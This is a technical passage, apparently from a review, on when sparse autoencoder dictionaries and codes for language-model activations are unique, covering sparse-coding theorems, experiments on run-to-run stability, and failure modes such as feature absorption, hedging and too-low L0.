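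Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, studied a similar problem in real language models. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to activations to change a trait of the output, such as its formality. For small changes, adding $v$ at strength $\alpha$ changes the output scores by about $\alpha J v$, where the matrix $J$ describes how sensitive the outputs are to the activation. If $J v_0 = 0$ for another vector $v_0$, then $v$ and $v + v_0$ have the same effect. This argument has a gap because $J$ depends on the prompt, so $J v_0 = 0$ would need to hold for every prompt.

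Venkatesh and Kurapath also steered a Llama model and a Qwen model toward five traits, including formality and sentiment. Adding a random perpendicular direction to a steering vector had an average effect size of 0.12 for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen. Effects below 0.2 are usually considered negligible. The small effect is not very surprising, because a random direction among thousands of dimensions will usually have little to do with any one trait.

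A second experiment compared steering vectors from two methods. The vectors often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities from −0.54 to 0.32, but their effects differed by at most about 0.25. This is better evidence that several directions can have the same effect. However, two vectors would also score similarly if neither changed the trait much, so the result is convincing only where both clearly changed it.

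### The pragmatic reply

If the goal is to predict or control a model, researchers may not need the one true decomposition. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. Smith later took the similar view that SAEs are more useful for exploration and approximation than for finding a model's true variables.

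Neel Nanda and colleagues defended a pragmatic approach to interpretability in 2025. As Joshi and colleagues describe it, researchers should choose practical tasks where success would bring them closer to their ultimate goal, then judge methods by how well they do on those tasks. Reconstruction error and sparsity would matter only if they helped with the tasks.

How precisely researchers need to recover the variables depends on what they want to use them for. A linear classifier can do equally well after any invertible linear mixing of its inputs, so for linear classification it would not matter whether an SAE found $a$ and $b$ or $p$ and $q$. Joshi and colleagues suggest that steering may need only the right group of related directions, while editing a specific piece of knowledge needs the individual variables.

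Joshi and colleagues object that success on a practical task may not carry over to new situations. Two decompositions could do equally well in testing, but only one might keep working when the data change. Classifiers built on SAE latents have failed on new kinds of data. Pragmatists can respond by testing on more varied data, which Joshi and colleagues agree partly addresses the problem. Proofs of identifiability have a similar limitation, since they apply only where their assumptions hold.

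The pragmatic reply limits what researchers can claim. Those who rely on it can say that a direction changes how honest a model's answers are on certain prompts, but not that it is *the* honesty feature in the model. They also can't treat the number of latents in an SAE as a count of the model's concepts. Most importantly for safety, they can't conclude much from failing to find a latent. A latent that tracks deception could help them catch a model deceiving people, but its absence from the dictionary would not show that the model is honest.

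## When theory says a sparse dictionary is unique

The 2019 theorem covers factors that have a density, which excludes any factor that is exactly zero on a large share of inputs. Its proof applies a continuous transformation to each factor to make the distribution Gaussian, which is impossible when many of the factor's values are exactly zero. Sparse features also give the data a shape that changes under rotation, so a rotation can be detected.

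Suppose an activation space has two features, with directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and only one is active at a time. Every activation lies on one of the two axes, so the data form a cross. A dictionary rotated by 45 degrees would need two active latents for each activation, so an SAE limited to one active latent can't reconstruct the data with it. Two Gaussian factors with equal variances form a round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation.

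The same idea applies when several features are active at once. Suppose a space has three dimensions and two features are active at a time. The activations then lie on planes, one for each pair of features that occur together. If feature $a$ occurs with $b$ on some inputs and with $c$ on others, the two planes meet in a line, and that line is the direction of $a$. But if $a$ and $b$ always occur together, their activations lie in a single plane, and any two different directions in that plane fit equally well. So for the dictionary to be unique, the features have to occur in varied combinations as well as sparsely.

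### Unique codes for a known dictionary

In an easier version of the problem, the dictionary is known and only the code is unknown. An activation with $N$ entries gives $N$ equations for $K$ unknown latent values. Since $K$ is larger than $N$, infinitely many codes usually reconstruct the activation exactly. *From Sparse Solutions of Systems of Equations to Sparse Modeling of Signals* (Bruckstein, Donoho and Elad, 2009) reviews when the sparsest of these codes is unique.

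Their main tool is the spark of a dictionary, the smallest number of atoms that are linearly dependent. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ give the same reconstruction. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so the atoms with nonzero entries in $z - z'$ are linearly dependent, and there must be at least $\text{spark}(D)$ of them. But $z - z'$ has at most as many nonzero entries as the two codes have together, so the two codes can't both have fewer than $\text{spark}(D)/2$ active latents. If one code does, it is the unique sparsest code for that reconstruction.

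The "red triangle" example had three atoms in a plane, $a$, $b$ and $c = (a + b)/\sqrt{2}$. Any two of them are linearly independent but all three are not, so the spark is 3 and the guarantee covers only codes with one active latent. The code $a + b$ has two active latents, and the same vector can be written with one, as $\sqrt{2}\,c$.

A dictionary of random atoms has a spark of $N + 1$ with probability 1. In 768 dimensions, codes with up to 384 active latents would then be unique, as long as the reconstruction is exact. For a dictionary that someone has trained, though, finding the spark means searching through combinations of atoms. A cheaper measure is the mutual coherence $\mu$, the largest absolute cosine similarity between any two atoms. The spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, so a code with $k$ active latents is the unique sparsest code if

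$$k < \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{\mu}\right).$$

Below this limit, practical algorithms also find the code. Orthogonal matching pursuit adds one atom at a time, choosing the one that most reduces the error. Another algorithm looks for the code with the smallest L1 norm among those that reconstruct the input exactly.

### The bound for 4,096 atoms in 768 dimensions

Nelson and colleagues trained SAEs with 4,096 atoms on activations with 768 dimensions. That many atoms can't all be nearly perpendicular. According to a bound that Bruckstein and colleagues quote, the lowest possible coherence is

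$$\mu_{\min} = \sqrt{\frac{K - N}{N(K - 1)}} = \sqrt{\frac{3328}{768 \times 4095}} \approx 0.0325.$$

Putting this value into the condition gives $k < 15.9$, so the guarantee stops at 15 active latents even for an ideally arranged dictionary. Nelson and colleagues used $k = 40$. Covering 40 would require a coherence below $1/79$, or about 0.0127, and 4,096 atoms can't reach that in fewer than about 2,500 dimensions.

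Most dictionaries do much worse than the ideal. A set of 4,096 random directions in 768 dimensions has about 8.4 million pairs, and the most similar pair typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.19. At that similarity, the guarantee holds only up to around $k = 3$. A single pair of near-duplicate atoms would reduce it to $k = 1$ for the whole dictionary.

Codes with 40 active latents may still be unique. The spark of a random dictionary allows unique codes with up to 384 active latents. The coherence bound is pessimistic because it is calculated as if every pair of atoms were as similar as the most similar pair and all the overlaps added up. In a typical set of 40 atoms, the similarities are much smaller and partly cancel out.

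The restricted isometry property is a less wasteful condition, and it also tolerates errors. A dictionary has this property at level $\delta$ if

$$(1 - \delta)\|z\|^2 \le \|Dz\|^2 \le (1 + \delta)\|z\|^2$$

for every sufficiently sparse $z$. Suppose it holds for all vectors with up to $2k$ nonzero entries, with $\delta < 1$, and suppose two codes with $k$ active latents both reconstruct an activation to within a distance $\epsilon$. Their reconstructions are then at most $2\epsilon$ apart, so

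$$\|z - z'\| \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\sqrt{1 - \delta}}.$$

Small reconstruction errors therefore allow only small differences between the codes. A high spark does not guarantee this, because linearly independent atoms can still be nearly dependent.

In *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?*, Hillar and Sommer (2011) report that $N \ge C k \log(K/k)$ dimensions are enough for recovery with suitable dictionaries, including many random ones, where $C$ is some constant. With $k = 40$ active elements and a dictionary of $K = 4096$, $k \log(K/k)$ is about 185, so 768 dimensions would be enough if $C$ were about 4 or less.

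A guarantee for one particular distribution can hold under even weaker conditions. A worst-case guarantee has to cover every set of 40 atoms out of 4,096. There are more than $10^{96}$ such sets, and almost none of them will ever occur as the set of active atoms on real text. If the sets that do occur are well behaved, ambiguity in the others doesn't matter.

### Unique dictionaries

An SAE has to learn the dictionary as well as the codes. *On the uniqueness of overcomplete dictionaries* (Aharon, Elad and Bruckstein, 2006) gives conditions under which only one dictionary fits the data, up to order and scale. Every activation must combine exactly $k$ atoms, and every possible set of $k$ atoms must produce at least $k + 1$ activations. The atoms' strengths must vary enough for activations from one set to span its whole $k$-dimensional space, and activations from different sets must not fall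 into such a space by accident. Both the true dictionary and any rival must also give unique codes.

Hillar and Sommer removed the requirements on the rival dictionary. In the simplest case, $k = 1$, suppose the data contain one multiple of each true atom, and a rival dictionary of the same size reconstructs each multiple with a single atom. Then every true atom is parallel to some rival atom. Two true atoms can't be parallel to the same rival atom, because then they would be parallel to each other and the true codes would not be unique. The two dictionaries therefore match one to one. For larger $k$, the proof uses the earlier argument about planes and lines. It matches the subspaces that sets of $k$ atoms span, then the intersections of those subspaces, and continues down to single atoms.

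If the conditions hold, any method that reconstructs the data exactly with $k$-sparse codes has found the true dictionary. Training runs with different random seeds would then find the same dictionary whenever they reach such a solution, though the seed might still affect whether they reach one.

The drawback is the amount of data. With random strengths, Hillar and Sommer's theorem uses $k + 1$ activations from every set of $k$ atoms, or

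$$(k + 1)\binom{K}{k}$$

in total. For $K = 4096$ and $k = 40$, this is about $10^{98}$ activations. Nelson and colleagues trained on about $5 \times 10^8$. Hillar and Sommer note that computer experiments succeed with less data than their estimates, so the number mostly reflects the method of proof.

Assuming random codes greatly reduces the number of samples needed. Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, proved that on the order of $n \log n$ samples determine the codes for a dictionary with $n$ atoms in $n$ dimensions. For 768 dimensions, that is about 5,100 samples times an unspecified constant. Their efficient algorithm recovers the dictionary if the codes are sparse enough. *A note on the sample complexity of the Er-SpUD algorithm* (2016) proves that a modified version needs only about $n \log n$ samples, and cites an earlier proof that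 the original fails when the share of active latents exceeds a constant times $\sqrt{\log n / n}$. These results require a dictionary with no more atoms than dimensions, but SAEs have many more.

For larger dictionaries, Schnass's *On the Identifiability of Overcomplete Dictionaries via the Minimisation Principle Underlying K-SVD* shows that the true dictionary can be a local minimum of the objective of K-SVD, a classical learning algorithm. The result assumes atoms that cover all directions evenly and random codes with a symmetric distribution. Most SAEs allow only positive latent values, so their codes are not symmetric. *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* (2016) extends uniqueness to noisy data, proving that small measurement errors typically change the dictionary and codes only slightly.

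A more serious gap is that Hillar and Sommer compare only dictionaries of equal size. A dictionary with more atoms can be sparser than the true one. For example, if the true dictionary has three atoms for color and three for shape, each colored shape uses two atoms, but a dictionary with nine atoms, one for each combination, uses only one. Nobody knows how many atoms a language model's dictionary should have.

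The theorems also assume that the activations are sparse linear mixtures. Klindt and colleagues argue that they should be, because networks trained for classification recover the variables behind the data up to a linear map. They argue that sparse coding can then separate those variables up to their order. The linear recovery requires that the relation between the variables and the activations is invertible and that training reaches the global optimum.

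### Three obstacles for sparse autoencoders

In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson and colleagues identified three obstacles that prevent ordinary SAEs from benefiting from these guarantees, and proposed a remedy for each.

ReLU and TopK SAEs don't allow negative latent values, so they need two atoms to represent a direction and its opposite: $d$ and something close to $-d$. The absolute cosine similarity between these atoms is near 1, which makes the coherence bound useless. Nelson and colleagues therefore used AbsTopK, an existing variant that keeps the $k$ values with the largest magnitude, whether positive or negative.

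In a poorly conditioned dictionary, some sets of atoms are nearly linearly dependent, so different codes can give almost the same reconstruction. The remedy is a penalty that pushes apart atoms that are likely to be active together.

**Weak encoders.** A standard SAE encoder computes the code in one pass, but finding the best sparse code usually takes several steps, even if the dictionary is known. Nelson and colleagues replaced the encoder with one that refines its code five times:

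$$z^{(i)} = \text{AbsTopK}\left(S z^{(i-1)} + W(x - b)\right), \qquad z^{(0)} = 0.$$

The learned matrix $S$ lets each latent's value depend on which other latents were active in the previous step.

### A stable dictionary with unstable codes

Two SAEs can learn the same dictionary and still describe activations differently. Nelson and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 3.2 by constructing a dictionary with four atoms in one plane. For example, these could be

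$$e_1 = (1, 0), \quad e_2 = (0, 1), \quad p = \tfrac{(2, 1)}{\sqrt{5}}, \quad q = \tfrac{(1, 2)}{\sqrt{5}}.$$

The activation $(1, 1)$ equals $e_1 + e_2$ and also $\frac{\sqrt{5}}{3}(p + q)$. Both codes reconstruct it exactly with two active latents, so neither reconstruction error nor the number of active latents favors one over the other. The theorem states that if the problematic plane is in use, then for any continuous encoder using this dictionary, another continuous encoder reconstructs equally well but activates different latents on some inputs.

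This shows that stable atoms are not enough, but it doesn't show how often real SAEs have the problem. The proof uses an extreme dictionary whose atoms all lie in a space of only $k$ dimensions. With $k = 40$, it could reconstruct only activations in a 40-dimensional subspace of a 768-dimensional activation space. *Diagnosing and Fixing Latent Recovery in Sparse Autoencoders* reaches the same general conclusion, that exact reconstruction and a correct dictionary do not guarantee correct codes. It traces the errors partly to similar atoms and partly to an unstable interaction between encoder and decoder.

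### When two runs must agree

Nelson and colleagues use a weaker, approximate form of the restricted isometry property to rule out such ambiguity. For any two inputs in the data, the latents active in either code form a set $S$ with at most $2k$ members. The approximate property requires the restricted isometry inequality only for vectors $z$ whose nonzero entries lie in such a set.

This condition is much easier to meet than low coherence. For a typical set of 80 random atoms in 768 dimensions, random matrix theory gives $\delta \approx 0.75$, safely below 1. So the condition can hold for $k = 40$ with the same kind of random dictionary for which the coherence bound limited $k$ to about 3.

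Researchers can also measure how close a trained SAE comes to it. For atoms of length 1, Nelson and colleagues use

$$R(S) = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{i \ne j \in S} (d_i \cdot d_j)^2,$$

written here in an equivalent form. It is zero if the atoms in $S$ are perpendicular. Checking every pair of inputs would take too long, so they compute $R$ for the $2k$ latents that respond most strongly to a single input. Adding $R$ to the training loss gives the penalty mentioned above.

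Their Theorem 3.6 considers two SAEs that satisfy the approximate property and reconstruct every activation to within $\epsilon$. It needs two conditions on the codes:

- For every latent, some two inputs share that latent and no other.
- Within each set of latents that are active together, the strengths vary in all $k$ directions.

The dictionaries and codes of the two SAEs then agree up to order and sign, with differences that shrink to zero as $\epsilon$ does. The proof again matches subspaces. Activations that use the same $k$ latents in the first SAE lie near a flat $k$-dimensional patch. The second SAE must cover the same region, so one of its patches must nearly coincide with this one. Two patches that share one latent meet along that latent's atom, and matching these intersections pairs up the atoms of the two dictionaries.

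Nelson and colleagues later formalized the main steps in Lean, a proof checker, with help from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In the process, they found that the original condition on varied strengths was too weak and repaired it. They also found that two other assumptions in the paper were unnecessary. The Lean proof does not derive a suitable batch of inputs from the repaired condition, a step the paper proves separately.

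The theorem is about agreement between runs. Its condition on shared latents applies to the learned codes, whatever the true features are. If a general feature is active whenever a specific one is, correct codes would violate the condition but codes with absorption could satisfy it, so two SAEs might reliably learn the same wrong features.

The theorem also demands very accurate reconstruction. With perfectly perpendicular atoms, the most favorable case, its limit on the error is

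$$\epsilon \le \frac{\zeta}{24\sqrt{k}},$$

where $\zeta$ measures how varied the strengths are. Nelson and colleagues scaled the activations to length 1, so $\zeta$ can be at most about 1, and for $k = 40$ the error must stay below about 0.007 on every input. Their SAEs for a language model had mean squared errors of 0.15 to 0.18, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.4. The theorem therefore explains what could make SAEs stable, but it doesn't apply to any of these trained SAEs.

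### Synthetic data and real activations

Nelson and colleagues trained each SAE design with several seeds. The synthetic data came from 4,096 known atoms in 768 dimensions, with 40 active at a time. The real data were activations from layer 12 of Pythia-160M and from DINOv2, an image model.

For each pair of runs, they matched the atoms and averaged the absolute cosine similarity of the matched pairs. They also measured the overlap between the latents that the two runs activated on the same input, dividing the number active in both runs by the number active in at least one. Each table cell gives the atom similarity, then the latent overlap.

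| SAE design | Synthetic, random atoms | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61, 0.11 | 0.81, 0.40 | 0.84, 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94, 0.49 | 0.87, 0.63 | 0.86, 0.52 |
| AbsTopK with penalty | 0.93, 0.49 | 0.86, 0.53 | 0.85, 0.59 |
| AbsTopK with penalty and multistep encoder | 1.00, 1.00 | 0.80, 0.38 | 0.81, 0.36 |

With 40 active latents, an overlap of 0.40 means roughly 23 match, and 0.63 means about 31 do. So two ordinary TopK runs on Pythia differed in more than a third of their active latents, although their atoms looked fairly similar.

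On synthetic data, the remedies worked almost perfectly. Allowing negative values made the dictionaries agree, but the codes still differed. Nelson and colleagues then kept the learned dictionaries and computed new codes with orthogonal matching pursuit. This raised the overlap from 0.49 to 0.91, which showed that the dictionaries were good and the problem was in the encoder. The multistep encoder raised the overlap further, to 0.997, and cut the squared error from 0.318 to 0.001. Even this error is larger than the theorem's conditions allow, which suggests that they are stricter than necessary.

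In a harder synthetic test, the true atoms formed clusters of similar directions. The multistep design still did best, with an overlap of 0.87. With the simple encoder, the penalty reduced $R$ from 0.229 to 0.095 but did not improve reconstruction. The multistep SAE reconstructed the data far better and had an $R$ of 0.230. The penalty is therefore risky when a network's real features are similar to one another, because a dictionary of nearly perpendicular atoms would then be wrong even if it were well conditioned.

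The results on real activations were quite different. On Pythia, most of the improvement came from allowing negative values. The penalty did improve the dictionary, reducing $R$ from 0.183 to 0.114, close to the 0.103 expected for 80 random atoms. Codes from matching pursuit agreed more as a result, with overlap rising from 0.40 to 0.47, but overlap for codes from the SAE's own encoder fell from 0.63 to 0.53. On DINOv2, the penalty helped the encoder slightly.

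The multistep encoder had the lowest reconstruction error on both real models but also the least stable codes. On Pythia, its squared error was 0.148, against 0.166 for TopK, but its overlap between runs was slightly lower, so reducing the error did not make the runs agree more.

Nelson and colleagues think the main remaining difficulty is optimization, perhaps along with SAEs too small to represent the data. Alternatively, the activations may have no unique description with 40 active latents. The synthetic data had one because they were built as exact sums of 40 atoms from a dictionary of the right size. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

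Greater stability did not make the SAEs more useful either. Nelson and colleagues ran four tests from the SAEBench benchmark collection on the Pythia SAEs. AbsTopK, the most stable design, came last on three, two of them by tiny margins. Accuracy at detecting labeled concepts ranged only from 0.906 to 0.909. The study covers one dictionary size and only TopK-style SAEs, so other designs might behave differently.

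### Why a simple encoder cannot find the best codes

The amortization gap is the difference between the codes an encoder produces and the best possible codes. In *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill and Klindt (2024) proved that a standard encoder always has this gap if the features outnumber the dimensions and at least two features can be active together.

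The proof combines single features into pairs. Let $h_{ij}$ be the amount that the linear part of the encoder contributes to latent $j$ when only feature $i$ is active. If feature 1 has strength $s_1$, a correct encoder must have $h_{11} = s_1$. When features 1 and 2 are both active, the linear part adds their contributions, so latent 1 receives $s_1 + h_{21}$. The correct value is still $s_1$, so $h_{21}$ must be zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that every off-diagonal entry of $h$ is zero, so with $N$ features, $h$ has rank $N$. But the activations have only $M < N$ dimensions, so the rank can't exceed $M$, and no such encoder exists.

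The proof uses a ReLU, but the same reasoning applies to TopK and JumpReLU, which also leave the values of active latents unchanged. The proof shows that some codes must be wrong, but not by how much. An encoder could still activate the right latents and get their strengths slightly wrong.

O'Neill and Klindt estimated the gap on synthetic data with 16 features in 8 dimensions, three active at a time. When the methods had to learn both the dictionary and the codes, optimizing each code separately produced codes that correlated over 10% better with the true codes than an SAE's did.

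They also tried a stronger encoder, with one hidden layer, on activations from GPT-2. It lowered the normalized error from 0.062 to 0.051, with about 40 latents active in each model. Automatic interpretation scores for 200 latents were similar to those of an ordinary SAE, which partly addresses the worry that a powerful encoder would find less interpretable features. But about 70% of the latents in both models were dead, meaning they had stopped activating, and the experiment did not compare seeds. The results on Pythia suggest that a stronger encoder can improve reconstruction without making the features more reproducible.

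### Where training can get stuck

Even if the best solution is unique, gradient descent may not reach it. Tang, Saini and colleagues (2025) studied this problem for SAEs and related methods in *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability*. They call a solution a partial minimum if changing only the encoder or only the decoder cannot improve it, as long as the same features activate the same latents.

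In their simplest example, the features are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and an SAE with two latents can activate only one at a time. Suppose the first latent has encoder weights $(1, 1)$ and atom $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$, while the second is dead. Both features activate the first latent with value 1, so the SAE reconstructs both as $(\frac{1}{2}, \frac{1}{2})$. This is the best compromise for a single latent. The dead latent receives no gradient, so it can't learn either feature. A perfect solution with one latent per feature exists, but small training steps don't reach it from this starting point.

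Tang and colleagues prove that such bad solutions are common. Suppose the features form groups, at least one with several members, and an encoder can assign each group to one latent. Then there is a partial minimum with exactly this grouping and a positive error. They also show how hierarchical features can lead to absorption in the same way. But a partial minimum can be a saddle point, where changing the encoder and decoder together would reduce the error, so we can't tell from the theorem how often training gets stuck.

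The theory also assumes extreme sparsity. The analysis replaces the true loss with an approximation that treats each feature separately, which requires that at most one feature is active on average. SAEs for language models often use dozens of latents per input. Even the synthetic benchmark that Tang and colleagues built to test their theory has up to ten active features on average.

Their paper also proves that an SAE can reach zero error without recovering any true feature. This is compatible with Hillar and Sommer's result because the loss in the proof lets several latents jointly reconstruct one feature. If the SAE could use only one latent for each isolated feature and had no more latents than features, the argument for $k = 1$ would apply, and the SAE would have to find the true directions to reach zero error.

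As a remedy, Tang and colleagues propose fixing some atoms near directions that researchers already know. On their benchmark, a TopK SAE then recovered 87.6% of the other features, up from 84.9%. The directions in real networks aren't known in advance, so for image embeddings they used the average embedding of each labeled class. These anchors are a form of supervision, so researchers who follow the disentanglement study's first recommendation would have to disclose them. Resetting dead latents needs no labels, and in an SAE for Llama 3.1 8B it led to a lower final error, as one would expect if dead latents had been keeping the SAE in a poor solution.

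## What sparsity assumes, and when it favors the wrong features

SAEs rely on sparsity where disentanglement methods relied on independence. Sparsity can rule out many of the rotated solutions that independence allowed, but it can also favor the wrong features.

An L1 penalty also brings back a form of independence. Suppose every latent value follows an exponential distribution, $p(z_i) = \lambda e^{-\lambda z_i}$, whatever the other latents do. Then

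$$-\log \prod_i p(z_i) = \lambda \sum_i z_i + \text{constant},$$

which is the L1 penalty for a code without negative values. The penalty therefore suits features that occur independently of one another. Many concepts do not, since every dog is an animal and every comma is a punctuation mark.

### A dictionary sparser than the true one

Suppose a network represents "animal" along $a = (1, 0)$ and "dog" along $d = (0, 1)$, and half of the animals it reads about are dogs. A dog is also an animal, so its activation is $a + d$, while the activation for any other animal is $a$. Here are two dictionaries that reconstruct both activations exactly:

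| Dictionary | Code for another animal | Code for a dog | Average L0 | Average L1 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ and $d$ (true) | $a$ at 1 | $a$ at 1, $d$ at 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| $a$ and $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ | $a$ at 1 | $(a + d)/\sqrt{2}$ at $\sqrt{2}$ | 1.0 | 1.21 |

The second dictionary is sparser by both measures, so training favors it over the true one. A standard encoder can compute its codes perfectly, with

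$$z_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2), \qquad z_2 = \text{ReLU}(\sqrt{2}\, x_2).$$

A latent that appears to represent "animal" may not activate on dogs, because the dog latent has absorbed the animal direction. More data or a stronger encoder would not fix this. Comparing runs with different seeds might not reveal it either, since both runs could have the same problem.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem and proved that it can develop gradually. In terms of the example, they subtract $\delta d$ from the encoder weights of the animal latent and add $\delta a$ to the dog atom. As $\delta$ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect while the L1 cost falls. Their proof lets the dog atom grow longer than 1, which exaggerates the saving. With atoms of length 1, the cost of a dog's code is

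$$(1 - \delta) + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2},$$

which still falls all the way from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$. Gradient descent can therefore move steadily from the right dictionary to the wrong one.

Chanin and colleagues also trained an SAE on four perpendicular features. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature could occur only together with another, that pair showed absorption and the other two features were unaffected. Absorption also occurred without a strict hierarchy. When the more specific feature occurred without the general one 5% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 on inputs with both features.

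The second dictionary loses no information, because the amount of "animal" in an activation is $z_1 + z_2/\sqrt{2}$. It might be good enough for detecting dogs. But someone who relies on the animal latent to detect animals would miss half of them, and a latent for deception could miss cases of deception in the same way.

A strong sparsity penalty can also have the opposite effect, where specific concepts disappear into a general one. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, although it differs from the problem above. They consider a family of concepts with a shared direction $v$, such as "fruit", where each member adds its own perpendicular part of length $\alpha$. If $k$ members are present at once, using one latent for each costs $\lambda k$ with no error. Using a single latent for $v$ costs $\lambda$ plus an error of $\alpha^2 k$, which is cheaper if

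$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}.$$

When one member is present, the single fruit latent never gives a lower loss. When two are present and $\alpha = 1$, it gives a lower loss once $\lambda$ exceeds 2. Trained TopK SAEs switched near the predicted point in 12 of 16 synthetic settings. So the same hierarchy can produce different mistakes, depending on the penalty and how many related concepts occur together.

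### Words that start with S

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real language model by studying the first letter of a word, a concept with unambiguous labels. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and trained a linear probe for each letter, which is a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. Each probe served as a reference for the direction that encodes its letter.

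One SAE for layer 3 had a latent that seemed to stand for "starts with S". Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.81. On the word "short", however, it was inactive, and a latent for "short" was active instead. The "short" latent's atom had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with the probe direction, about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

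Silencing the "short" latent strongly reduced the model's preference for S as the answer. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe direction from the latent's atom, silencing the latent no longer had a significant effect. The small component that the atom shared with the probe direction therefore carried the information the model used to spell the word.

They then searched for similar cases automatically. They counted a case as absorption if the letter's main latents were all inactive, the probe still detected the letter, and one other latent, aligned with the probe, had by far the largest effect on the answer. Absorption occurred in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones for Gemma and smaller sets for Llama and Qwen models. Wider and sparser SAEs had more of it, as we would expect from the dog example.

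The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting the data, so the exact rates are somewhat arbitrary. They think the measure underestimates the problem, because it misses cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the main latent is only weakened. First letters may also be an unusually bad case, because the model has learned the spelling of thousands of words and each word determines its first letter. Looser hierarchies could produce milder absorption.

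### Dictionaries that are too small

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that small dictionaries have a problem of their own, so using a smaller dictionary to reduce absorption may not be safer.

Suppose an SAE has only one latent for the animal and dog activations, and ignore its offsets. With $a$ as its atom, it reconstructs other animals perfectly but misses $d$ on every dog, for a mean squared error of 0.5. The best atom points along $(1, 0.62)$ and has a mean squared error of 0.19. It reconstructs both kinds of input imperfectly, but its average error is lower because squaring makes one large error count more than several small ones. The latent then represents a mixture of "animal" and "dog".

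This problem, called feature hedging, comes from the reconstruction error, so a stronger sparsity penalty often doesn't fix it. It can happen whenever features are correlated, even if they don't form a hierarchy. In the paper's experiments with two features and one latent, the SAE learned one feature correctly when the two were independent. When the features tended not to occur together, it mixed in a negative amount of the second. With two latents, it recovered both features despite the same correlations.

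Even very wide SAEs seem to miss some of a language model's features. To estimate hedging without a list of true features, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training. If the old atoms contained parts of features that now had their own latents, further training should remove those parts. The researchers measured how far the old atoms shifted along the new ones and subtracted the shift along random directions.

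For Gemma-2-2B, this measure was much higher in SAEs with 4,096 latents or fewer, but remained above zero at 65,536. In one case, a new latent responded to stylesheet links in web pages, and the old latent that changed most responded to "rel", an HTML attribute used in such links. The measure shows that atoms depend on which other latents are available, as hedging predicts, but it can't show that the atoms became closer to the model's own features.

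### Limits on active latents that are too low

An SAE with a dictionary of the right size can still learn the wrong features if too few latents can be active at once. In *Sparse but Wrong* (2025), Chanin and Garriga-Alonso built synthetic activations from five perpendicular features, each present 40% of the time, so the true L0 was 2. The first feature was positively correlated with each of the other four. An SAE with an L0 of 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started from the correct solution but had an L0 of 1.8, and training mixed the first feature into the latents for the other four.

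On data with 50 features and a true L0 of 11, an SAE trained with an L0 of 5 had a lower mean squared error (2.73) than an SAE with the true dictionary and the same L0 limit (4.88). Setting L0 too low damaged every latent, while many latents were still correct when it was too high.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also proved that when L0 is below the true value, the correct SAE is not even a local minimum of the error. Better optimization would make this problem worse, unlike the poor starting points and dead latents that Tang and colleagues studied. SAEs whose L0 started high and decreased to 11 during training learned the right features, but those whose L0 started low and increased did not fully recover.

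These results undermine the common practice of comparing SAEs by plotting reconstruction error against L0 and preferring the design with the lower curve. When L0 is below its true value, such a plot would rank a wrong dictionary above the correct one.

Since nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measured the average absolute cosine similarity between atoms, which rises when the same feature is mixed into several of them. In the synthetic data, this similarity was lowest at the true L0. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it began to rise sharply below an L0 of about 200. Performance on more than 100 labeled classification tasks also peaked near 200. Because many published SAEs have an L0 below 100, the researchers concluded that most are too sparse.

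The case for an L0 of 200 is less certain than the synthetic results. The similarity measure works if the true features are nearly perpendicular, but a real model might place related features close together. For one Gemma layer, the curve was also nearly flat over a wide range. Earlier work on first letters found the cleanest latents at an L0 of about 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half. Those numbers aren't directly comparable because the SAEs were different. Still, the best L0 may depend on which features a researcher cares about. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that an L0 of 750 was too high for some latents and too low for others.

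### The shapes that each encoder can separate

The choice of $\sigma$, the function that sets most latents to zero, adds further assumptions. Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Projecting Assumptions*, describe it as a projection. The encoder first computes a list of numbers $v$ from the activation, then replaces it with the nearest point in a set $\mathcal{S}$ of allowed codes:

$$z = \arg\min_{\pi \in \mathcal{S}} \|\pi - v\|^2.$$

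For example, when $v = (3, -1, 2)$, a ReLU SAE returns $(3, 0, 2)$, the nearest code without negative values. A TopK SAE with $k = 1$ also limits the code to one nonzero value, so it returns $(3, 0, 0)$. JumpReLU combines a ReLU with a second projection that switches each latent on or off.

The allowed set determines the region of activation space where a latent can be active. For a latent to stand for one concept, this region has to match the region the concept occupies. The table includes Hindupur and colleagues' SpaDE, which measures how far an activation is from a set of learned points.

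| Design | Where a latent is active | What this assumes about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | In wedge-shaped regions | Concepts differ in angle, and all need the same number of latents |
| SpaDE | Near a learned point | Distance separates concepts |

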